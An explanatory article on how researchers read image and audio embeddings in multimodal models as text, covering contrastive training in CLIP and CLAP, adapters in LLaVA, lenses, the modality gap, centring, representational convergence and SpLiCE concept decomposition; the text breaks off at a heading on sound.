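# Reading image and audio embeddings as text in multimodal models

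## What does it mean to read an image or a sound as text?

Multimodal models are neural networks that take in images or sound as well as text. They convert each input into one or more embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that each represent a word, a picture, a piece of a picture or a stretch of sound. Reading an embedding as text means finding the words, phrases or captions whose vectors lie closest to it and taking them as a description, called the readout, of what it represents. Researchers use readouts to label pictures and recordings without training a new classifier, and to inspect a model's processing before it produces an answer.

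A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, divides a photograph into small square patches and computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared the vector for one patch of a photographed church tower with vectors that the model's language part computes for words in a large collection of captions. Among the best matches was the vector for "clocks", from the phrase "large tower with clocks". The method found this word by comparing vectors; the model did not output it. How much the word reveals about the model depends on how image and word vectors came to be comparable and on how the match is measured.

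### Vectors, tokens and layers

There are two common measures of closeness. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their first numbers together, then their second numbers, and so on, and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(h,r)=\frac{h\cdot r}{\|h\|\,\|r\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way. The vectors' lengths don't affect it.

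Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the work of Krojer and colleagues, for example, "belfry" comes apart into "b", "elf" and "ry". A model's vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens, and its embedding matrix is a table with one row, itself a vector, for each of them. When text comes in, the model looks up the row for each token and passes the resulting sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

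$$h_i^{l}=h_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+f_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the hidden state, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{l}$ comes from attention, the mechanism that brings in information from other positions, and $f_i^{l}$ comes from a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's entry in a second table, the unembedding matrix. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

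Since every layer only adds to a running vector, hidden states at all depths have the same number of dimensions as the entries of both tables (between 3,584 and 4,096 in the models that Krojer and colleagues trained adapters for). This makes it possible to compare a hidden state from any layer with any word in the vocabulary, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is meaningful.

### Two encoders, one space

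A model can be trained directly to make pictures and words comparable. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* with CLIP, trained on 400 million images and accompanying texts from the internet. CLIP's image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a single vector, and a linear map then takes each vector into a shared embedding space.

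Training proceeds in batches. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ ways of matching an image with a text, of which only $N$ are real. The training adjusts both encoders so that the real pairs have higher cosine similarity than the rest. In the notation of Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, slightly simplified, the quantity to minimise is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

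where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the embeddings of image $i$ and text $i$, scaled to length 1 so that their dot product is their cosine similarity, and $t$ is a positive number that the model learns. The first fraction compares the right text for image $i$ with all the texts in the batch, and the second compares the right image for text $i$ with all the images. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which sets each correct caption against 32,767 supposedly wrong ones. "Supposedly", because a batch may well contain two photographs of dogs whose captions would fit either; Zhai and colleagues call the assumption noisy and imperfect.

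The loss depends on relative similarity. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the only other caption in the batch. Radford and colleagues start $t$ at about 14 and cap it at 100. At 14 the first fraction is already about 0.8, and at 100 it exceeds 0.9999, so increasing the difference further would barely reduce the loss. A matching pair can therefore satisfy the objective without being close in absolute terms. *BiCLIP* (2026) notes a modality gap, a separation between the regions that images and texts occupy, in both CLIP and SigLIP, the variant in which Zhai and colleagues score each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question.

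The objective also works on the text as a whole. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict captions word by word, but it learned slowly. A much simpler model that predicted only which words occur, regardless of order, learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet (a standard set of labelled photographs) three times as fast, and switching to matching made training another four times as efficient. The drawback may be that an image embedding needs to hold only enough information to tell one caption from another.

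To read an image in such a space, the user writes candidate descriptions, the text encoder embeds each one, and the readout is the description whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. With class names as candidates, CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

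The same method works for sound. In *CLAP*, Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022) trained an audio encoder and a text encoder on 128,010 captioned recordings, using the same kind of symmetric loss. On ESC-50, a benchmark of everyday sounds, choosing the label with the highest cosine similarity gave 82.6 per cent accuracy, against 81 per cent for human listeners. Accuracy depended on how the labels were worded, even with the same recordings and audio encoder. The 82.6 per cent result used the sentence "this is a sound of [class label]"; accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent with "i can hear [class label]" and to 81.2 per cent with the bare label.

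Audio training sets have since grown to nearly the size of CLIP's, though open image-text collections now contain billions of pairs. *LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) introduces CLAP2, a family of models trained on 365 million pairs, still with the standard CLIP objective. The largest averages 53.6 per cent across 30 audio tasks, compared with 35.2 for the earlier LAION-CLAP. Two other audio models captioned about 94 per cent of the 500 million clips from which the training set was drawn, giving each a short caption averaging 12 words and a long one averaging 29. If these captions seldom mention some quality of a sound, CLAP2 has little opportunity to learn which words describe it.

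### An encoder joined to a language model

The other kind of model has no joint training of two encoders at its centre. It takes an existing language model and feeds it images in place of some of the words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA in this way from CLIP's image encoder and Vicuna, an open language model. What connects the two is an adapter, which in the first version was a single matrix $W$:

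$$H=W\cdot Z$$

$Z$ contains the encoder's vectors for the image, and $H$ contains vectors of the same size as the rows of Vicuna's embedding matrix. Liu and colleagues first trained the adapter $W$ alone on 595,000 captioned images, keeping the encoder and Vicuna fixed. This training adjusted $W$ to raise the probability that Vicuna gave to the correct caption. They then trained $W$ and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of questions, answers and descriptions. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, describes LLaVA as a minimal template with a strong encoder, a shallow adapter and a capable language model. Audio models can follow the same plan, with an audio encoder in place of the visual one.

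LLaVA-1.5, the version in many readout experiments, differs in two ways that matter here. In Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, the adapter is a network of two layers and the images are larger, 336 pixels on each side. Neo and colleagues describe the path of an image through this model:

1. The model crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches, in a grid of 24 by 24.
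2. CLIP's encoder computes one vector for each patch. Attention in the encoder runs in every direction, so the vector for a patch on the church tower may already contain information from elsewhere in the picture.
3. The adapter maps each of the 576 vectors into the language model's input space. The results are the visual tokens.
4. The model places the visual tokens before the token embeddings of the user's question. If the question has 10 tokens, the language model receives a sequence of 586 vectors.
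5. The language model processes the whole sequence and generates an answer token by token.

*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports that the smaller LLaVA-1.5 has 24 layers in its encoder and 32 in its language model, so a researcher can take a readout at many points. Each position in the language model can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, the hidden states at the 576 visual positions are therefore the same whatever the question is, and a readout from them cannot reflect what the user asked.

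The adapter's training never compares a visual token with a word. It raises the probability that the language model outputs the right caption. Placing the patch of the tower near the embedding of "clock" could achieve this, but any other location from which Vicuna's layers can recover the caption would work equally well. CLIP's training does raise the cosine similarity between images and text, so that similarity is a natural readout for CLIP. But it only indirectly encourages individual visual tokens to resemble words. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* that CLIP aligns the image as a whole with its text, whereas the language model receives the image patch by patch. Whether visual tokens resemble words is therefore an open empirical question, and the answer may depend on the kind of word vector used for comparison.

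### The general form of a lens

A lens is a fixed rule that turns a model's internal vectors into readouts. Krojer and colleagues show that several lenses share one form. Each starts from a set of candidate descriptions, and each candidate has a reference vector $r_j$. Given an internal vector $h$, the lens

1. computes a score $s_j=f(h,r_j)$ for every candidate;
2. selects the $k$ candidates with the highest scores, often five;
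3. returns their descriptions.

Lenses differ only in their candidates, their reference vectors and the function $f$. Label matching in CLIP and CLAP fits the same form, although the user supplies the candidates.

| Method | Candidates | Reference vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label matching in a shared space | Labels or captions that the user supplies | Outputs of the text encoder | Cosine |
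| Embedding lens | Tokens in the vocabulary | Rows of the embedding matrix | Cosine |
| Logit lens | Tokens in the vocabulary | Entries of the unembedding matrix | Dot product |
| LatentLens | Words in stored sentences | Hidden states of those words | Cosine |

The church tower readout includes "clocks" within a phrase because it came from LatentLens. The embedding lens and the logit lens return only single tokens, which may be word fragments such as "elf".

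The choice of reference vectors determines what a readout can show. Fan and colleagues wanted to know what a visual token contains when it enters the language model, so their method, EmbedLens, uses the rows of the embedding matrix rather than the unembedding matrix. They argue that when a readout through the unembedding matrix produces a sensible word, one cannot tell whether the meaning came from the encoder and adapter or from the language model's own layers.

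The choice of score can matter just as much. For example, the internal vector could be (3, 4), with four candidates that are also vectors of two numbers.

| Candidate | Reference vector | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.60 |
| grass | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.80 |
| lawn | (0.8, 0.6) | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| the | (4, −1) | 8 | 0.39 |

For "lawn", the dot product is 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. The internal vector has length 5 and the reference vector has length 1, so the cosine is 4.8 / 5 = 0.96. For "the", the dot product is 3 × 4 − 4 × 1 = 8, but the reference vector has length √17, about 4.12, so the cosine is only 8 / (5 × 4.12), or about 0.39. The readout is therefore "lawn" by cosine and "the" by dot product. "The" has the highest dot product, even though it points furthest from the internal vector, because its reference vector is more than four times as long as the others.

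A language model ranks possible next tokens by dot product, without correcting for vector length, so a logit lens has to use the dot product to show what the model would predict from a given hidden state. Cosine is better suited to finding which candidate an embedding most resembles in direction.

Krojer and colleagues found that the internal vectors of visual tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as those of text tokens. Length doesn't change the ranking under either score, because it multiplies every dot product by the same amount and cancels out of every cosine. It can still distort apparent confidence. In the example, softmax over the four dot products gives "the" a probability of 94 per cent. Halving the internal vector to (1.5, 2) lowers this to 70 per cent, though the direction is unchanged. Unless a lens first rescales the hidden state, a high probability may partly reflect a long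 vector.

A lens can also return only words on its candidate list. Without "lawn" among the four candidates, the cosine readout becomes "grass", with a fairly high cosine of 0.80, and nothing in the output shows that a better word is missing. If the internal vector is instead replaced with (−3, −4), which points away from all four candidates, the lens still returns "the", with a cosine of −0.39.

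## Why do image and audio embeddings line up with words, and how closely?

A readout works only if image or audio vectors are arranged somewhat like word vectors. Training on images or audio paired with text, as in CLIP and CLAP, is designed to create this similarity, while training an adapter may create it as a side effect. Some of it may exist even before any joint training, if separate models learn similar relations among things from different data.

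### One modality as the anchor

Few datasets match every kind of data with every other kind. Videos come with soundtracks, but most recordings have no caption. ImageBind, which Girdhar and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, handles this by pairing everything with images. It keeps a CLIP-style image encoder and text encoder fixed, and trains an audio encoder to place a soundtrack near frames from the same video. It trains separate encoders for depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings in the same way. The training never pairs a recording with a caption, so sound and text become comparable only because both lie near images.

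LanguageBind, by Zhu and colleagues (2023), uses language as the anchor instead. It freezes a text encoder and trains encoders for audio, video, depth and infrared images to match text descriptions. CLAP had already paired audio directly with text, and LanguageBind extends this to several modalities that share one text encoder.

The choice of training pairs matters for reading audio as text because two embeddings that are both similar to a third may not be similar to each other. Suppose a recording has a cosine of 0.6 with a video frame, and the frame has a cosine of 0.6 with a caption. Each angle is about 53 degrees, so the angle between the recording and the caption could be anything from 0 to about 106 degrees, and their cosine anything from 1 down to −0.28. Training on pairs of recordings and captions directly adjusts the similarity that the readout will use.

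An image anchor also favours sounds with a visible source. A video frame of a guitar doesn't show whether it is in tune, and a frame may show no sign of a hum from the next room. With a language anchor, captions can describe these qualities, but a person or another model has to write them, whereas video already pairs images with sound.

### Two narrow cones

Image and text embeddings stay apart even in a space built for comparing them. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP, scaled every vector to length 1, and averaged the image and text vectors separately. The distance between the two averages was 0.82.

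The distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding limits how similar matching pairs can be on average. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2(1-\cos)$. The average squared distance between images and their captions must be at least the squared distance between the two averages, 0.82², or about 0.67. The average cosine of a matching pair is therefore at most 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66. It reaches that limit only if every image embedding differs from its caption embedding by the same vector.

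Embeddings of unrelated items of the same kind are also quite similar. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings had an average cosine of 0.47 between pairs of images and 0.51 between pairs of captions. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions have cosines near zero, so these averages show that each modality occupies a narrow cone. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found the same two cones, with cosines across modalities clustering near zero. A photograph of a dog may well lie closer to a photograph of a lorry than to the word "dog". Label matching still works because all the candidates are text.

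Liang and colleagues trace part of the gap to the random weights models start with. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between pairs of embeddings was 0.99, meaning the embeddings lay in a narrow cone. This happened even when the input was random noise. When they initialised a model 25 times with different random weights, each version had a different cone. Two encoders with separate random weights therefore start with their embeddings in separate regions.

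The training objective then keeps the image and text embeddings apart. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other and recomputed the loss. With the multiplier $t$ at 100, CLIP's final value, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. Closing the gap became more favourable at smaller values of $t$, and fine-tuning CLIP with $t$ at 10 or 1 greatly reduced or closed it. Ambiguous pairs seem to contribute to the gap. In a simulation with six pairs, where two of the images each lay closer to the other's caption, the loss pushed the modalities apart, but it stopped doing so once the mismatch was removed.

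To separate the two causes, they trained one small CLIP model from an ordinary start and another whose text embeddings they had first rotated onto the image embeddings. The gap went from 1.19 to 1.30 in the ordinary model and from 0.04 to 0.75 in the rotated one. A gap can therefore form without initial separation, though initial separation makes it larger. These were short runs on one caption dataset in batches of 64, so the proportions may differ for a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also reports a gap at the end of training, in a simulation that eliminates the suspected causes, including initialisation. It proposes the name "contrastive gap", after the kind of loss that CLIP uses. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and captions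 that contain less information than their images.

It's unclear whether the gap should be removed. Liang and colleagues found that widening it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent, while narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent. Yi, Douady and Chen note that two earlier studies that tried to narrow the gap after training reported possible losses in performance.

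### Subtracting the average

The usual remedy for readouts is mean-centring, which subtracts from each vector the average of its own group, so that features shared by all images, or by all words, no longer dominate the comparison. Bhalla and colleagues centre CLIP's image and word vectors this way before decomposing an image into concepts.

Suppose a picture of a dog has the embedding (1, 0, 2, 0) and a picture of a cat has (0, 1, 2, 0). The first two numbers represent the content, and all pictures share the large third number. The candidate words share a large fourth number.

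| Candidate | Vector | Cosine with dog picture, raw | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0.00 | −0.87 |
| photo | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 0.40 | 0.00 |

Before centring, the readout for both the dog picture and the cat picture is "photo". The cosine between the two pictures is 0.80, while the cosine between the dog picture and the word "dog" is 0.20. The average picture is (0.5, 0.5, 2, 0), and subtracting it from the dog picture leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0). The average word is about (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 2), and subtracting it from "dog" leaves (0.67, −0.33, −0.33, 0). The cosine between these remainders is 0.87, so the readout becomes "dog".

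The result depends on which pictures go into the average. If both pictures had shown dogs, the subtraction would have removed "dog" along with everything else they shared. For centring, it is safer to average a broad collection of photographs than only the few images under study.

Centring also shifts a group of vectors without rotating it. Suppose the text encoder had swapped the first two numbers, putting "dog" at (0, 1, 0, 2) and "cat" at (1, 0, 0, 2). Both averages would stay the same, but the centred readout for the dog picture would be "cat", at 0.87. A rotation could fix this, if we count reflections as rotations, but finding the right one requires some known pairs.

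A rotation leaves the angles within a group unchanged, so it can't help where two items are similar as images but not as text, or the reverse. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, give examples from separately trained encoders. Two street scenes had a cosine of 0.96 as images but only 0.44 as captions. Two pictures of a small bird on a branch had a cosine of −0.06 as images but 0.97 as captions. The two cosines differed by more than 0.4 for about 2 per cent of pairs in the dataset. The typical difference in cosine between an image encoder and a text encoder was 3.3 times that between two text encoders. For CLIP's two encoders it was 2.9 times, so training on image-caption pairs had reduced it only slightly.

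### What an adapter can do with one matrix

An adapter can do more than shift or rotate embeddings, since even a single matrix can stretch some directions and discard others. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues made this approach well known with an experiment in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022). They froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, and trained one matrix between them to produce captions. They tried three encoders with different exposure to language. CLIP had learned from captions, NF-ResNet50 from sorting images into named classes, and BEIT from predicting hidden parts of images without any labels.

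On a set of 37,000 animal pictures, the caption named the right animal 59 per cent of the time with CLIP, 43 per cent with NF-ResNet50, 13 per cent with BEIT and 0.4 per cent with an untrained encoder. BEIT's wrong answers were usually close to the right animal in a standard taxonomy, about as close as those of CLIP and NF-ResNet50. Its vectors conveyed roughly what sort of animal was in the picture but didn't separate the categories that English names. After extra training on image classification, BEIT's captions improved greatly and outscored CLIP's on one benchmark.

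Merullo and colleagues measured the text that GPT-J generated, so their results don't show whether the mapped vectors were close to the right words when they entered the model. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied this question with a similar design in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B through a linear adapter and examined Gemma's hidden states with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The dictionaries were learned from text alone, and each entry has a verbal description of the text that activates it.

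Venhoff and colleagues measured how accurately the dictionary could rebuild the hidden states at image positions, what share of its entries it needed, and how often the description of a strongly active entry matched something in the picture. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. The team concluded that visual vectors fit the language model's features only from the middle layers onwards.

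Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, found much earlier alignment by working in reverse, from a word to an image. They took the hidden state for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and centred it by subtracting the average for 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image until its centred hidden states pointed in the same direction. Finally, they asked GPT-5 to name what the image showed, with the category as a hint.

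At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and activities and 70 per cent of the seasons, but almost no famous people or nationalities. Without the hint, it recognised only animals reliably. These figures are lower bounds, because some images may have failed only because the search for pixels went wrong. In Gemma 3, recognition collapsed around layers 15 to 20 of 34. The collapse may be peculiar to that model, since Wybitul and colleagues found none when they tested InternVL 3 on animals.

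The two studies can both be right. Wybitul and colleagues removed the average difference between images and text, while a dictionary learned from text may rebuild an image vector badly just because of that difference. They also showed that a picture matching the word exists, which is weaker than showing that "Jupiter" would be the nearest word to an ordinary photograph of Jupiter. Some of the pictures contained the concept's written name, and they didn't count these, so it is unclear how much of the early alignment comes from how things look and how much from reading text.

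The layers where visual information is present may also differ from those where the model uses it. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) studied PaliGemma, which has 18 layers. Its image vectors changed little up to layer 10, and patches that looked alike already had similar vectors on entry. Copying the hidden states of image positions from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 hardly changed the predicted words (a divergence of 0.20), while doing the same for text positions changed them drastically (34.23). Attention from the last text position to the image peaked at layer 16. These results suggest that the image arrives largely processed and that the text positions draw on it late. However, comparing patches with each other shows only that the image vectors are well organised, not whether they are close to words.

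### Similar structure in separate models

One matrix can join two independently trained models, which suggests that their representations already had something in common. In 2024, Huh and colleagues generalized this idea in the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' representations of reality converge as the models grow and train on more data, whichever modality they learn from. If so, reading images as text should become easier and more exact as models improve.

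The main evidence came from comparing neighbours. For each of 1,024 pairs of image and text, Huh and colleagues found the ten nearest images according to an image model and the ten nearest texts according to a language model, and counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated this with larger collections. The overlap fell from 13.5 per cent with 1,024 pairs to 0.8 per cent with 15 million. Two models of the same modality still shared 35 to 62 per cent of their neighbours in large collections. When Koepke and colleagues instead made each neighbour list 1 per cent of the collection's size, the overlap between images and text stayed stable.

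The modalities therefore share only coarse structure. In a small collection, the nearest match to a car is another car in both modalities because there is nothing closer. In a large one, the nearest image may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption describes a car of the same make. Longer captions improved the match, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. A smaller test on 100,000 captioned sound recordings gave the same pattern. In that test, stronger language models matched the audio encoder no better than weaker ones, and Koepke and colleagues think this may be because the captions were short.

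In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models' representations are unrelated. When they corrected for this by shuffling the pairs to measure the score expected by chance, the apparent convergence of overall structure largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that these "near" neighbours made up about 1 per cent of a small collection, a coarse level of similarity at which they also find agreement. Both results suggest that a readout of "car" is more trustworthy than a readout of the car's make or pose.

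Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that models of two modalities end up the same apart from a rotation if both kinds of data depict one world and the training pairs connect the same states of it. They offer this as a reason why ordinary language models, which learn by predicting the next token, align only partly with vision models. Gideoni and colleagues argue that no linear map can match language and vision embeddings exactly. They tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" on words and on averaged pictures of the same concepts. Text models placed the right answer among their top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, and vision models less than 45 per cent. However, their theorem concerns exact equalities, which real embeddings don't satisfy in either modality, so it doesn't rule out a map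 that works approximately, like Merullo and colleagues'.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for shared structure, though it compares models' Jacobian spaces rather than the usual embeddings. A model's Jacobian space is made up of one direction for each word, the direction in which a small push to the model's hidden states would most increase its tendency to output that word. Murphy and Brostow fit a rotation from one model's space to another's on some words and test it on others.

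When a vector from one language model was rotated into another, it affected the scores of other words much as the receiving model's own vector did, with a correlation of 0.72 in late layers. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78. Murphy and Brostow also tested the method across modalities. They took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to half of the image patches in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model processing a picture of two dogs. Qwen3-VL then answered "elephant" when asked about that half and still answered "dog" for the other half. Across 24 pairs of objects and four source models, such substitutions succeeded 92 per cent of the time.

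This evidence shows which pushes change the output, but it doesn't imply that a visual token lies near its word. Without a fitted map, the patch vectors at the same point in Qwen3-VL had no detectable similarity in arrangement to language-model hidden states. Qwen3-VL had also learned from images paired with text, so Murphy and Brostow repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that were not trained on such pairs. Rotated vectors still worked in both directions, but with only 20 to 23 per cent of the strength of the receiving model's own vectors, and two-thirds of the effect on a class extended to related classes. The image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2 lost their alignment in this space once Murphy and Brostow removed what the models' text encoders could account for. Some of the structure that the classifiers share with language models may also have come from their labels, because their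 1,000 categories come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English word meanings.

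## How is the embedding of a whole image or clip turned into words?

Models such as CLIP and CLAP represent a whole photograph or recording as a single vector in an embedding space shared with text. The simplest way to turn that vector into words is label matching, which picks one description from a list. Other methods split the vector into several named parts, or train a language model to write a sentence from it. These give fuller descriptions, but more of the words may come from the method rather than from the image or sound.

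### Choosing from a list

Label matching only ranks the labels it is given, so the result depends on which labels are on the list. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, tested a 2021 CLIP model on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. On photographs from 20 of the classes, the model chose the right label 85.5 per cent of the time when the list held only those 20 names. When the other 80 names were added, accuracy on the same photographs fell to 70.7 per cent, although the image embeddings had not changed. A newer SigLIP model's accuracy also fell, from 97.2 to 88.9 per cent.

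Whole captions can also serve as candidates, but they are more specific than labels, so the right one is harder to find. *COMET* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a CLAP model on Clotho, a set of recordings with five captions each. The model ranked a correct caption first for 21.9 per cent of the test recordings and in the top ten for 58.6 per cent. Some of the apparent errors may be captions that fit the recording well but were written for a similar one.

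### A mixture of concepts

A photograph usually shows more than one thing, but the ten labels nearest to its embedding may be mostly near-synonyms, such as "dog", "dogs" and "puppy". SpLiCE, which Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead looks for a small set of concepts that can be combined to rebuild the image's vector.

Let $z$ be the image embedding after centring, scaled to length 1. The columns of the matrix $C$ are the embeddings of the candidate concepts, and $w$ lists how much of each concept to use. SpLiCE finds the weights that minimise

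$$\tfrac12\|Cw-z\|^2+\lambda\|w\|_1,\qquad w\ge 0$$

The first term measures how far the mixture is from the image's vector. The second adds up the weights and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, so that every use of a concept has a cost. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter readout. (Bhalla and colleagues write the objective multiplied by two, which leads to the same weights.)

For example, suppose that $z$ is (0.8, 0.6), "yellow" is (1, 0), "fruit" is (0, 1) and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The two concepts are perpendicular, so the quantity to minimise splits into two separate parts:

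$$\left[\tfrac12(w_1-0.8)^2+0.1\,w_1\right]+\left[\tfrac12(w_2-0.6)^2+0.1\,w_2\right]$$

Setting the derivative of the first part to zero gives $w_1-0.8+0.1=0$, so the weight of "yellow" is 0.7. The same calculation gives "fruit" a weight of 0.5. The penalty lowers each weight by 0.1, which makes the rebuilt vector, (0.7, 0.5), shorter than the original, but the cosine between the two is still 0.9997. If $\lambda$ were 0.7, the weight of "yellow" would be 0.1. The formula would give "fruit" −0.1, which the constraint would raise to zero, so "fruit" would not appear in the readout.

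The vocabulary matters as much here as in label matching. If it also contains "lemon" at (0.8, 0.6), the best solution is "lemon" alone, with a weight of 0.9. Its loss is 0.095, compared with 0.13 for the mixture of "yellow" and "fruit". The readout no longer includes "yellow", even though the picture hasn't changed. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why most concepts in SpLiCE readouts are nouns, since "lemon" is a shorter way of expressing "yellow" and "fruit".

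SpLiCE excludes negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Even when a word has a clear opposite, the two embeddings don't point in opposite directions in CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues compared 71 concepts with their antonyms and found an average cosine of 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after. Putting "not" in front of a concept changed its embedding even less than switching to the antonym did, with averages of 0.87 before centring and 0.61 after. There is therefore no simple way to tell from a CLIP embedding that something is absent.

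Bhalla and colleagues use a vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases. These are the most common in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of images and texts from the web, after removing near-duplicates. Their method also assumes that the embedding of a combined image is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. They checked this by pasting two photographs into opposite corners of a blank image. On ImageNet, the best approximation to the new embedding was about 0.48 times the first photograph's embedding plus 0.45 times the second's. Its cosine with the true embedding was 0.76, so the sum is a useful approximation but doesn't capture the whole embedding.

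Researchers can check a SpLiCE readout by rebuilding the embedding from the chosen concepts and matching it to labels. When Bhalla and colleagues did this with 20 to 35 concepts per image, accuracy fell little on most datasets. Larger losses appeared in later comparisons, including those by Ozdemir and colleagues and by Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*.

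| Images | Tested by | CLIP, per cent | SpLiCE, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (SUN397) | Bhalla and colleagues | 67 | 66 |
| Everyday objects (VOC 2007) | Bhalla and colleagues | 92 | 83 |
| ImageNet | Peirone and colleagues | 61.9 | 42.9 |
| Bird species (CUB) | Ozdemir and colleagues | 47.4 | 7.0 |

The tests used different CLIP models and settings, but the pattern fits an explanation that Bhalla and colleagues give for ImageNet. Many of its classes are species, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words can't describe. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably. A mixture of common words often can't distinguish one warbler from another, though it can distinguish a kitchen from a beach.

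The rebuilt embeddings also had low cosine similarity with the originals, often no higher than with a vocabulary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to information in CLIP's embeddings that isn't about meaning, such as lighting or camera position. But their readouts include "macro shot" and "blackandwhite bw", so words can describe at least some of that information. The vocabulary may also lack the necessary concepts. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that if the true concepts aren't combinations of those on a fixed list, no choice of weights can remove the error. A low cosine similarity doesn't show which explanation is right.

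SpLiCE has been most informative about collections of images. Bhalla and colleagues averaged its readouts for the classes "man" and "woman" in CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled photographs. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten strongest concepts for women, while the only clothing among the top 50 for men was "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The team checked the 600 pictures of women and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. For ImageNet's kimono class, "doll" was the seventh strongest concept, although every picture showed a real person. That word seems to come from CLIP or its training captions rather than from the photographs.

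They also used the readout to edit embeddings. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and rebuilt the embeddings. Accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent at detecting glasses, but only from 97 to 96 per cent at classifying gender. The two concepts therefore carried much of the information about glasses and little about gender.

### The same method for sound

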